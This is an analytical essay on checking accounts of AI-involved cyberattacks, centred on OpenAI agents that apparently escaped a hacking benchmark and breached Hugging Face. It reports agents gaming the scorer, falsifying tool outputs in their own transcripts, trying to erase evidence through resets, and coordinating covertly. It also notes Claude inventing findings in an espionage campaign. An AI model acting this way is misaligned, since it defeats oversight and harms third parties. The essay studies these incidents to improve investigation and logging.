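The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent saw the real time, for instance in a web server's reply. They discarded times that contradicted the order of the transcript. They then interpolated between the known times, assuming that each transcript entry in between took equally long.

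Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at entry 200 and 10:10 at entry 300. Entry 250 is halfway between them, so its estimated time is 10:05. In general, if entries a and b have known times T(a) and T(b), an entry i between them has an estimated time of T(a) + (T(b) − T(a)) × (i − a)/(b − a).

The estimate is inaccurate when some actions take much longer than others. If the agent in the example spent eight of the ten minutes waiting for entry 210 to finish, entry 250 happened at about 10:09. The error cannot exceed the interval between the two known times, so the method works well where known times are close together.

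The investigators could not interpolate before the first known time or after the last one. For those periods, they extended the agent's pace if at least four nearby times lay close to a straight line. Otherwise, they relied on the transcript's approximate start or end time.

The method was tested by hiding a known time, estimating it from its neighbours and comparing the estimate with the true time. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds. Nine out of ten estimates were within about a minute of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off.

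These results are better than the typical accuracy because known times tend to come in clusters, so when the investigators hid one, another was usually still close by. They mostly didn't test long stretches without known times or the beginnings and ends of transcripts, where they acknowledge that estimates may be off by hours. A harder test would hide all the known times in a two-hour stretch and then estimate times in the middle of it.

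OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The investigators thought they already knew the times of ten, and they were right to within a few seconds. They had interpolated the times of the other ten, and those estimates were right to within a few minutes.

This check is valuable because the correct times came from another source, but it covered only ten interpolated actions. If a quarter of all estimates were worse than that, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time (0.75^10).

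The reconstructed times are accurate enough to establish the main sequence of the attack. Wijk and colleagues place the discovery of Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 UTC on 10 July, the first leak of data from a Hugging Face server at about 04:40 on 11 July, and the first command run there at about 16:00. OpenAI gives 09:41, 04:38 and 16:07. The agreement is encouraging, but the investigators may have taken some of these times from the companies' timelines.

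Claims that one agent did something first by a small margin are much weaker. At least three agents seem to have developed one technique before the agent whose version became popular, but the investigators concede that wrong times could explain this. Another event appeared to happen before the message board existed, and the investigators now think that the time, the order of the transcript or the classification was wrong.

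### Falsified records

Records have integrity if they match what happened and nobody has altered them. Some agents falsified parts of their own action records, and the investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total.

Wijk and colleagues stress in their summary that all the cases they found were small and obvious tests. These tests are unlikely to change the main account of the attack, which also rests on messages and on Hugging Face's evidence. But the count of 96 is a minimum, because a skilful falsification would be harder to notice and the investigators came across several cases that their search had missed.

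Wijk and colleagues doubt that agents went straight from crude tests to perfect concealment. They would expect intermediate attempts, or at least messages from agents boasting of success. This is a good argument, since the agents shared nearly everything else with each other, but it is weaker because the investigators did not search the board thoroughly for such messages.

The investigators also found no case up to 13 July in which an agent had changed earlier entries in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. Many agents had this goal, and some edited other logs, but those edits did not affect the transcripts. OpenAI assured the investigators that nobody had redacted the transcripts, and they saw no sign of redaction. They could not verify this because their terms of access did not let them search OpenAI's servers.

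OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but agents had obtained administrator rights over the package store at 08:46 UTC on 13 July, so they may have been able to delete or edit messages for about a week. Wijk and colleagues focus their discussion of this risk on the new compromise of 19 July, but OpenAI's timeline suggests that the risk began six days earlier.

The investigators think agents are unlikely to have materially altered the board. The agents had little reason to delete messages that helped them, and the transcripts contain only failed attempts at deletion. But nearly all the relevant transcripts end by 13 July, so they cover very little of the week in which deletion would have been easiest.

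OpenAI's staff were also disabling the agents' message repositories in the first hours of 20 July. A copy made before this cleanup would be better evidence than one made afterwards, but neither report gives the hour the copy was made.

Investigators could help detect deletions by comparing the records in the opposite direction, checking whether messages that agents wrote in their transcripts appear in the copied board. Wijk and colleagues came close to this when they built a second list of messages from the transcripts. That list had about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, while the board had just over 70,000 messages and files.

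They attribute most of the difference to messages that agents tried and failed to post, for example because the text was too long. They also estimate that their method counted 2 to 10% of messages twice. Both explanations are plausible, but deleted messages would produce the same kind of gap. The package store's replies would help distinguish these causes because they indicate whether each post succeeded. If the store accepted a message that is now missing, somebody probably removed it. Logs designed to expose later changes would make deletions much easier to detect.

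A few messages are better protected because agents signed them cryptographically. The agents began signing important messages on 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. Others can use a signature to check who sent a message and whether its text has changed, but not whether someone has deleted the whole message. By the end of the day, 19 identities had signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the ordinary messages.

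### Using AI to read the records

No small team could have read these transcripts in six days. At an average of only two million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about two billion words, and one person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 40 years to read them. The investigators' AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check fully.

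Wijk and colleagues caught several kinds of error. One AI agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An open-ended search for interesting behaviour produced many claims that did not hold up, but also found some real conflicts between agents.

The classifications also varied in accuracy. A search for agents that had considered alerting humans returned ten hits, but only three to six were real. Most of the 351 messages labelled as automatic reports on the scoring process are probably false positives. The AI could not reliably distinguish attempts to fool the scorer from attempts to alter logs, so the investigators merged the two categories in their charts.

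Results also depended on how strictly the AI applied a definition, so a figure is of little use without it. The final search found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches found around 50%, but they used looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

False positives are fairly easy to deal with because a human can read the hits. Missed cases are harder because nobody knows where to look for them. An early search for deception missed the falsified records. The investigators found some of them only in follow-up work during their third visit, then added a dedicated search that found many more. They could measure how often the AI misses important passages by classifying a few hundred passages by hand and checking how many of the important ones it finds.

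The most troubling error was a misjudgement. An agent in the attack used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private repositories, and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The AI agent that summarised this did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI agent to review the episode, it replied that the summary might have been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the change.

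Both reviewers had adopted the attackers' point of view. This is especially worrying because the investigators mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, readers asked whether the investigators could have used Claude or an open-weight model instead. The report does not explain its choice of model. The investigators did use GPT-5.6 Terra for some classifications, but a model from the same family may have the same tendencies. Another developer's model could also be too lenient, but its mistakes would probably be less similar. If both models independently classified the same random sample, humans could start by reading the cases where they disagreed.

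Humans also have biases, and investigators who worry about dangerous AI may see intent in ambiguous text. Cotra called the incident a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence. The surprise in the title is some evidence that Cotra was not simply confirming an expectation.

### What written reasoning reveals about motive

The investigators based most of their conclusions about motive on the agents' chains of thought. They used AI agents to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack between about 08:00 and 09:00 UTC on 11 July, the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons.

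| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a task solution or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment, or dividing up work | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent was supposed to attack | 25 |
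| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labels add up to 367, or nearly four reasons per agent. The AI also chose a main motive for each agent, which was learning about the scorer for around 60% and finding solutions or other runs for roughly 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to separate.

The 100 agents were not a random sample of the attackers either. They joined when the attack was already popular, so their reasons may differ from those of the agents that started it. JAN183411, which later became the first to run a command on Hugging Face's servers, had more of a vague hope of finding earlier agents' logs than a plan to obtain one particular thing. It reasoned that even logs of failed attempts might contain new ideas, and that it could help other agents.

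A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of why it acts. It may omit an influence or justify a decision the model would have made anyway. This is why Anthropic withdrew its claim about Claude's beliefs.

There are some reasons to take the agents' written reasoning seriously in this case. The agents wrote openly about cheating and about ways to deceive the scorer, and a dedicated search found no agent that planned to disguise its chain of thought. OpenAI also tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought, which reduces the training pressure to write innocent-looking explanations. But the agents may have written openly about cheating without including every reason for it.

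An experiment would provide stronger evidence than more reading. In a securely isolated copy of the test, researchers could give some agents the scorer's code and others the task solutions, then see which group stopped looking for a way into other systems. OpenAI has closed the main model to researchers, so nobody has been able to run this experiment.

### Where OpenAI and the investigators disagree

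Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the 91-page report by METR and Redwood has a narrower scope than OpenAI's. The narrower scope explains some of the differences between the two reports. Two other differences affect how readers should understand the incident.

The first concerns motive. OpenAI writes that agents in these tests "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". According to Wijk and colleagues, most of the attackers mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the main message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct final answer to any task. They held back because they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating.

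OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted those answers and passed. The agents' mistake was understandable, because, as a reader in the same online discussion pointed out, ExploitGym's public code does penalise answers that an agent first sees by an unintended route. The agents needed a convincing cover story, which makes the investigators' account of the attack more persuasive than one in which the agents were simply looking for answers.

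Both accounts can be broadly right. OpenAI's sentence describes cheating in the tests generally, while the investigators studied agents on one message board. The word "solution" is also ambiguous, because the record of a successful run contains an answer and may show how the scorer treated it. Either motive could explain why the agents opened the five customer datasets on Hugging Face.

The best evidence would be what the agents did with the data after downloading it. Searching the files for the answer to their own task would support OpenAI's version, while searching for scoring code or signs of how a run had been graded would support the investigators. The transcripts should contain those searches, and Hugging Face's log could confirm which files the agents chose to take.

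The disagreement about tampering matters more to anyone who relies on OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts to manipulate tool calls that it observed affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". But Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI had given them.

One possible explanation is that OpenAI's graders and monitors use a separate log that these agents did not affect. OpenAI may also mean only that agents never changed an entry after the system stored it, which would match the investigators' findings. The log would then be an accurate copy of what the system received, including some false information. Or OpenAI may have been describing a different set of runs, since the same passage also discusses behaviour during training.

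OpenAI probably knew about the altered outputs. The investigators discovered them by 16 August and sent OpenAI a revised report on 19 August, a week before both reports came out.

To settle the question, OpenAI could find the actions from the 96 transcripts in the logs that its graders and monitors used. It should then compare both versions with a record of what the computer actually ran, stored where the agent could not reach it. If the false outputs are also in the monitors' logs, OpenAI's statement is wrong or badly worded. If the monitors' logs contain the true outputs, OpenAI is right, and future investigators should ask for those logs instead of the transcripts.

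Several smaller discrepancies between the published accounts probably have simple explanations, but those explanations need checking.

| Point | Conflicting accounts | Possible explanation | Deciding record |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message on the main board, 8 July | OpenAI: 16:01 UTC; Wijk and colleagues: about 23:00 | An agent created test entries about seven hours before it posted a real message | The text of the 16:01 entry |
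| Credentials found on 10 July | OpenAI: 14; Wijk and colleagues: two | The agent may have tested two first and found the rest soon afterwards | That agent's transcript and Hugging Face's account records |
| First activity in the sandbox on Modal, 9 July | Hugging Face, in Schneier: 02:28 UTC; OpenAI: code first ran there at 08:30 | Hugging Face also counted test submissions, which may have come before the agents could run their own code | The sandbox's full log |
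| Places used for messages | OpenAI: 311 repositories disabled on 20 July; Wijk and colleagues: one main board up to 13 July | Agents may have created many of the repositories later | The repositories' creation dates and contents |
| Impossible tasks in ExploitGym | OpenAI: no model had solved 22% of tasks; the test's creators: 30 to 40% cannot be solved as intended | Models may have passed some impossible tasks by cheating | Transcripts of the successful runs |

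If 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks are impossible to solve as intended, that is about 270 to 360 tasks, but only 198 had never produced a correct answer in OpenAI's internal tests. Either the creators' estimate is too high, or models have passed roughly 70 to 160 tasks by some unintended route. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent obtained its answer, so some of the scores that OpenAI recorded as hacking ability may have come from cheating, even outside this incident.

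## Reconstructing an incident without access

Settling the remaining disagreements about the Hugging Face attack would require records that only OpenAI and Hugging Face hold. Most people who want to check a company's account never see such records, but they can still learn a good deal from the traces that agents and attackers leave in public places. For example, the researchers who followed OpenAI's agents through a German wiki used the wiki's public edits.

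### What public evidence can answer

Each kind of public evidence suits some of the five questions about an incident better than others.

| Evidence | Did it happen? | Was AI involved? | Which model? | How much did it decide? | What harm followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise | Yes, if others find the same traces | Rarely | Rarely | No | Partly: how far it spread |
| Public code and package histories | Yes, with dates | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Partly: who accepted or downloaded the code |
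| Web archives | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Malware samples | No, only that the code exists | Yes, if the code calls a model | Often | Partly: what the code leaves to the model | No, only what it could do |
| Court and securities filings | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes, if internal documents come out | Often, especially financial harm |
| Victims' statements | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Usually the best source |

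In July, Microsoft (2026) published indicators of compromise in a report on Russian hackers who had tampered with hotel Wi-Fi networks to infect guests' devices. The indicators included the address of a server the malware contacted and the name it used to hide on a computer. A company that finds either in its own logs has confirmed part of the report without having to trust Microsoft.

The public evidence of AI in that case is thinner. Microsoft reports that the hackers used AI in much of the operation, but the main clue readers can judge for themselves is one program's unusually thorough and consistent comments. Human programmers write good comments too. Even if an AI model wrote the program, that would not show that AI ran the attack.

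Public code sites and package registries record what an account submitted, when, and whether anybody accepted it. In the AI Security Institute's open-source case, these records were enough for a bystander to recognise an attack. But account owners can often edit or delete their contributions, so investigators need to make copies early. Web archives, which save dated copies of pages, can help. They are also the best way to find out what a company wrote before it edited a post, if somebody saved the page in time.

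A malware sample lets researchers see exactly what a program can do. If the program sends requests to a language model, the code usually shows which one. But the sample does not reveal whether anyone has used the program against a real victim.

Court cases can reveal internal documents that a company would never publish, but a complaint contains only one side's allegations, such as California's claim of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI. Securities filings are most useful for assessing financial harm, because investors can sue if they are misleading, but they seldom include technical detail. Victims know the damage best but are the least likely to know the attacker's motive.

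### The November 2025 espionage report

Anthropic published the best-known claim of an AI-run attack before 2026. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes how hackers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. It says a "handful" of the intrusions succeeded.

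The hackers split the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a real security firm. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

In its full report, Anthropic claimed that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. According to the company's shorter web summary, humans chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

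Neither document explains what the percentage measures. It could be a share of commands, working time or effort, and these could give quite different figures. In one of the report's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. The human share of working time would be between about 1% and 14%.

That calculation also leaves out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had to build the framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the system. Klein thought the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The human operator also had to review Claude's results before it moved from mapping a target to testing the target's defences. "Mostly autonomous" therefore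 fairly describes the hours spent on each target, but not the project as a whole.

Anthropic's report also treats speed as proof of autonomy. The web summary first gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. No human could type that fast, but ordinary scanning software can easily send requests at that rate. The speed therefore rules out a person working by hand, but it doesn't show who made the decisions. Anthropic had much better evidence in the hackers' prompts and Claude's replies, but it published no extracts.

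The report also named no victims and gave no indicators of compromise. It did disclose that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work. This disclosure makes the report somewhat more believable, but it also means that Claude's own records were not reliable evidence of a successful break-in. Anthropic wrote that its investigation had "validated" the successes but did not explain how.

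Critics mainly objected that nobody outside could check any of this. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that the main thing missing from Anthropic's report was indicators of compromise, which good incident reports include. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont added that the techniques were standard and that existing tools already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for coming forward but pointed out that readers could not tell which tasks AI had actually sped up or how often humans had stepped in.

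Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, went further and suggested that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger to get rules that would suit it. When a US senator expressed alarm, LeCun replied that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were playing the senator, The Stack reported. Anthropic may well benefit from such fears, and Meta competes with Anthropic, but we can't tell from either company's interests whether the campaign happened as described.

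Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it. Some outsiders could have checked the account, but the public cannot tell whether anyone did or what they found.

Anthropic added details in June 2026. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) counted 30 attack techniques in the campaign and wrote that the hackers had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. All three work on Anthropic's own investigations, so these details make the original account more specific but do not confirm it.

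Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists indicators for several cases. One case, involving a Russian espionage group, shows how evidence from different companies can corroborate an incident. Anthropic connects the group with the hotel Wi-Fi attacks in Microsoft's report, and the security firm ReliaQuest had described part of the same activity a week before Microsoft did. Microsoft could study the malware and the hijacked traffic, while Anthropic could see what the hackers had asked Claude to do.

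The two companies' accounts are only partly independent, because Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, and Anthropic published second. The match between the accounts is a reason to take Anthropic's investigators seriously in general, but both concern a different campaign from the one Anthropic reported in November 2025. The only public evidence for the 80 to 90% figure in that report is still Anthropic's own statement.

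### PromptLock and the withdrawn ransomware paper

On 27 August 2025, the Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced the discovery of the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware locks or steals a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. PromptLock used a freely available language model to write its attack scripts as it ran, and it could automatically determine whether to copy or encrypt files.

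ESET had found the samples on VirusTotal, a Google service where people upload suspicious files for scanning. A team at New York University had uploaded them after building the program to show that a language model could carry out a whole ransomware attack. The team recognised the program from the news and, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, told journalists that the code was theirs. The mistake was discovered two days after the announcement, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*.

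ESET updated its post on 3 September to say that the university's prototype "closely resembles" the samples, which is more cautious than the researchers' statement that the samples were their prototype. ESET also maintained that its findings were still valid.

ESET's analysis of PromptLock's code holds up, and its first announcement already called the program a proof of concept. The sample showed that AI was involved and which model it used. The error was about where the program came from, which could not be determined from the code. Calling it "ransomware" also encouraged readers to imagine criminals and victims, though no one has shown that an incident took place.

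The second error was more serious and much easier to find. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, reported that 80.83% of about 2,800 ransomware attacks were AI-driven. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a security vendor.

Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" in October. The paper cited CISA's public warnings about ransomware groups as evidence, but Gooding (2025) pointed out in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of them mention AI. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, mocked the methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Critics also noticed that the paper included malware inactive for years and did not make clear how it determined that an attack involved AI.

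Techzine reported that MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October and given the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. The Internet Archive still had a copy, so readers could check whether the critics had described the paper fairly.

CISA did not mention AI, so the cited evidence did not support the claim that the attackers used it. They may still have used it, but a critic only needs to show that the evidence does not support the claim. Anyone could have caught the MIT error by opening the sources in the footnotes, but the PromptLock story needed a correction from the program's creators.

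### Whose AI was it? The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The next day, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported one expert's view that the theft was the start of a wave of AI hacking. Binance did not publish its first findings until 3 November.

The findings describe a patient and mostly conventional operation that began in June. The hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two engineers' computers, then used a third engineer's computer to take the money. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that they also used a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools.

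Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, thinks the internal tool is the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal argues that the victim's AI matters here, not the attacker's. On 20 October, nine days before the theft, the hackers used the tool to help them reach two more engineers' computers. The other steps included a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused passwords and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and Segal said "none of it required a model."

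The case is a good illustration of how one word, "AI", can cover several different claims.

| Claim | Evidence that would show it | Status in the Binance case |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers used the victim's AI tool | The tool's logs, matched with the attackers' access | Binance reported it |
| The attackers also used AI of their own | A developer's account records, or malware that calls a model | Possible, but the reported steps did not require it |
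| An AI agent carried out the attack | Instructions and tool calls showing that a model chose the steps | The reported findings do not support it |

Segal's statement doesn't rule out that the hackers used AI. They could have written the fake recruiter's messages with a chatbot, and Binance would have no way of knowing. Segal has a commercial interest in fake interviews, because Cybore sells software that detects suspicious activity during video calls. But the argument relies on Binance's findings, so readers can follow it without trusting Segal.

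The claim that hackers "hijacked" the tool could mean that they logged in as an employee and gave it instructions, or that they hid instructions in something it read. Better control of employees' accounts would help against the first, but not much against the second. Someone with access to the tool's logs could tell which happened.

Landymore's (2026) headline for *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* blamed employees for "vibe coding", which means letting AI write software with little human checking. That claim about how Binance's engineers worked needs separate evidence, because a fake recruiter can just as easily fool an engineer who writes every line by hand.

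### Weighing rival explanations

A clue is only useful if one explanation predicts it better than another. Investigators can make this explicit in three steps. They list the rival explanations and estimate how probable each was before the evidence came in. For each clue, they estimate how likely it would be if each explanation were true. Then they combine the numbers with Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

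The prior odds are the probability of one of two explanations divided by the probability of the other before considering the clue, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the clue under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. A likelihood ratio of 1 means the clue does not help to choose between them.

Suppose an outsider knew three things about the Hugging Face intrusion before OpenAI came forward: the intruder had performed thousands of actions in short-lived sandboxes, its software resembled a harness for security research, and the only customer datasets it had opened were connected with AI hacking tests. In fact, Hugging Face published the third only later. All the probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

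| | Attacker directing an AI agent | Agent loose from a test | Attacker with ordinary tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the clues | 30% | 2% | 68% |
| Chance of the many short-lived sandboxes | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of the research harness | 30% | 60% | 5% |
| **Probability after these two clues** | **83%** | **11%** | **6%** |
| Chance of the choice of datasets | 2% | 40% | 2% |
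| **Probability after all three clues** | **27%** | **71%** | **2%** |

Each figure in the final row is the column's starting probability multiplied by the chances of the three clues, then divided by the total of these products for all three columns. Using odds gives the same answer. The starting odds that an agent escaped from a test, rather than being directed by an attacker, are 2 to 30, or 1 to 15. The likelihood ratios are 1 for the sandboxes, 2 for the harness and 20 for the datasets, so the posterior odds are 1/15 × 1 × 2 × 20, or about 2.7 to 1 in favour of an escape from a test.

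These numbers rely on hindsight, so they cannot show what anyone should have concluded in July. They do show that the datasets provide nearly all the evidence for distinguishing an attacker's AI agent from a developer's. The amount of activity is good evidence that an AI agent was involved, but it cannot show which kind.

The result is sensitive to the guess about how likely attackers are to choose those datasets. Attackers might also want the solutions to hacking tests. If that chance is 10% rather than 2%, the probability of a loose test drops from 71% to about 33%. Someone who disagrees with the conclusion can say which number they dispute, and both sides can look for evidence about it.

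Suppose a news site then reports the choice of datasets, citing Hugging Face. Once Hugging Face has published the finding, a news site is about equally likely to repeat it whichever explanation is true, so the article's likelihood ratio is about 1 and the outsider's odds should stay the same. If the outsider treated the article as a fourth clue and multiplied by 20 again, the odds would wrongly rise to about 53 to 1 and the probability to 98%.

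Clues can also overlap in less obvious ways. In the table, the sandboxes and the harness together favour an AI-directed attack over ordinary tools by 5 × 6, or 30 to 1. But both clues come from the same logs, and a research harness may routinely start many short-lived sandboxes. If, given the sandboxes, the harness is only twice as likely with an AI-directed attack as with ordinary tools, the combined ratio falls to 10 to 1. Investigators should estimate how likely each clue is under each explanation, given the clues they have already counted.

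If a list of explanations omits the right one, Bayes' rule cannot recover it, because an explanation given zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. Both explanations that Hugging Face put forward on 16 July, for example, involved an attacker, so it is sensible to reserve some probability for explanations that nobody has thought of yet. In most cases, the possibility that somebody planted the clue is also worth adding.

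### What "high confidence" means

Few investigators publish numbers like these. Many borrow the vocabulary of intelligence agencies, which is easy to misread because it treats probability and confidence separately. In the US system, words such as "likely" express a probability ("likely" means 55 to 80%), while confidence describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement.

High confidence generally means the judgement rests on good information, often from several sources, though it can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but lacks enough corroboration. Low confidence means the information is fragmentary or questionable. An analyst can think something very likely but have only low confidence in that estimate, because one new document could change it.

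Anthropic's web summary of November 2025 expressed "high confidence" that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The full report stated this as fact, without a confidence level. Anthropic's report of September 2026 called the same campaign "suspected state-sponsored". The company has not announced a change in its assessment, and the later wording may just be looser, but how certain the attribution seems could depend on which document someone reads.

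Klein gave CyberScoop some of the reasons. The hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of known Chinese state groups, and their targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. They mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein also had evidence that could not be made public.

The working hours are decent evidence that the hackers were in China but much weaker evidence of a state operation, because employees of a private Chinese company would keep the same hours. The targets and the overlaps are more useful for judging state involvement, but outsiders cannot judge the overlaps without seeing them.

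In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that sophistication was no longer a reliable signal of who was behind an attack, because AI had given small groups the abilities of large ones. Its examples included an espionage operation against roughly 50 organisations in which two of the operators were undergraduates. This weakens another possible clue to state involvement, the 2025 report's description of the operation as well resourced and professionally coordinated.

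Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, also questioned why a Chinese state group that could use a private model would choose an American service whose staff were likely to notice. Saade suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. A preference for the best tool available would also explain the choice. The Russian group in Anthropic's later report also relied on Claude at every stage, which makes it less surprising that state-linked spies would use an American model.

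### Copies that look like confirmation

Anyone seeking confirmation of the November 2025 campaign will find many references to it. MITRE includes it in its widely used catalogue of attack techniques. The AI Incident Database's *GTG-1002* page lists 34 reports. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, cited the campaign as proof that AI-enabled attacks had arrived, according to Joyce Cyber's *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (2026).

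Most of this information originally came from Anthropic. MITRE's entry cites the same single reference for every technique, and its descriptions closely follow Anthropic's report. The database groups its 34 reports under one incident, described as something Anthropic "reportedly identified". Joyce's expert judgement that the account is plausible deserves some weight, but it was based on the report, not on separate evidence that the attack took place.

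Details also change when articles repeat a company's account. Anthropic wrote that the hackers had tried to get into about 30 organisations around the world and succeeded in a few. CyberScoop's opening sentence said they had breached at least 30. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article about a congressional hearing in December 2025, described the global targets as "US targets". Such errors can help an investigator, because articles that share the same unusual mistake probably share a source.

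The MIT figure spread in the same way. Seven weeks before the paper disappeared, Sivesind (2025) repeated the 80.83% figure in *When Ransomware Meets AI* and assured readers that it came from "comprehensive, real-world data". A reader who found both the paper and the article would have had two sources for the same unsupported number.

A correction can also seem independently confirmed when it isn't. Techzine noted that even Google's AI Overview found no evidence for the figure, but the Overview automatically summarizes search results, so by then it may only have been repeating the critics. The critics were right, but their evidence was the text of CISA's warnings, not the Overview.

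The OECD monitor's entry blaming OpenAI's coding tool for the Hugging Face incident is wrong. Both OpenAI's full report and the one by METR and Redwood Research contradict it. The entry looks authoritative because it carries the name of an intergovernmental organisation and appeared a day after OpenAI's full report.

All three of the monitor's entries came from news coverage, and its software had neither transcripts nor server logs. The later entry is therefore no reason to doubt the primary reports, and the two earlier ones, which correctly describe models escaping from a test, do not confirm OpenAI's account. A reader who counted entries would favor the right explanation two to one without having looked at any evidence.

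## Keeping records that others can check later

An outsider can learn more from one record that a company could not have altered than from 34 articles that repeat the company's account. Few such records existed in 2026. Even at OpenAI, where outside investigators read about 1,300 transcripts, some of the evidence they needed was missing. Avoiding most of these gaps would have taken little effort.

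### What the investigators lacked

The transcripts didn't include the time of each action, but OpenAI looked up 20 of the times for Wijk and colleagues, which suggests that another of its systems had stored them. Adding the time to each action in the transcripts would have taken only a few bytes.

Resetting a container returned the agent's memory to an earlier state and removed its most recent actions from the transcript, but any messages it had posted stayed on the board. Some agents tried to trigger a reset to erase evidence that they had already seen the answer to their task. The investigators found no case in which this worked, though a successful attempt could have erased its own traces.

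Network traffic was also hard to trace to individual agents. OpenAI had intended its controls to prevent "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions". But many test runs shared one login to Artifactory, the package store, which made connections on the agents' behalf. Neither the login nor the store's network address could show which agent had made a request. OpenAI removed the shared login in early July, but agents could still use parts of the rebuilt store anonymously, and anonymous requests are no easier to trace.

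The list below follows from these gaps and from the falsified tool results that the investigators found. The retention periods are suggestions.

| Record | Problem in 2026 | Where to keep it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tool call with its full details, result, exact time and a running number | Investigators had to estimate times | Outside the agent's container and virtual machine | 1 year |
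| Written reasoning | It is the main evidence of motive, but also sensitive | With the tool calls, under tighter access | 1 year |
| Model version, instructions, permitted access and active safeguards | Victims could not tell what the agent's task was | With the transcript | 1 year |
| Resets, crashes and early endings, with the activity before them | Transcripts lost actions | Outside the container | 1 year |
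| Network connections, each with the run that caused it | Agents shared a login and an address | At every exit from the network | 1 year |
| Programs that the machine really ran | Agents falsified some tool results | Outside the virtual machine | 1 year |
| Alerts, who reviewed them, what they decided and why | OpenAI gave no reason for continuing on 27 June | A system that responders can add to but not edit | 5 years |

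A year is reasonable because companies may not discover an incident until months after it begins. The first known file that agents left in Artifactory dates from 20 April, 90 days before the alert of 19 July. If OpenAI had deleted records after 30 days, it would have lost the evidence of how the message board began. Anthropic found its January incident about seven months later, so even the six-month minimum that the EU AI Act will set for high-risk systems would have been too short. Once an alert looks serious, the company should stop deleting anything related to it.

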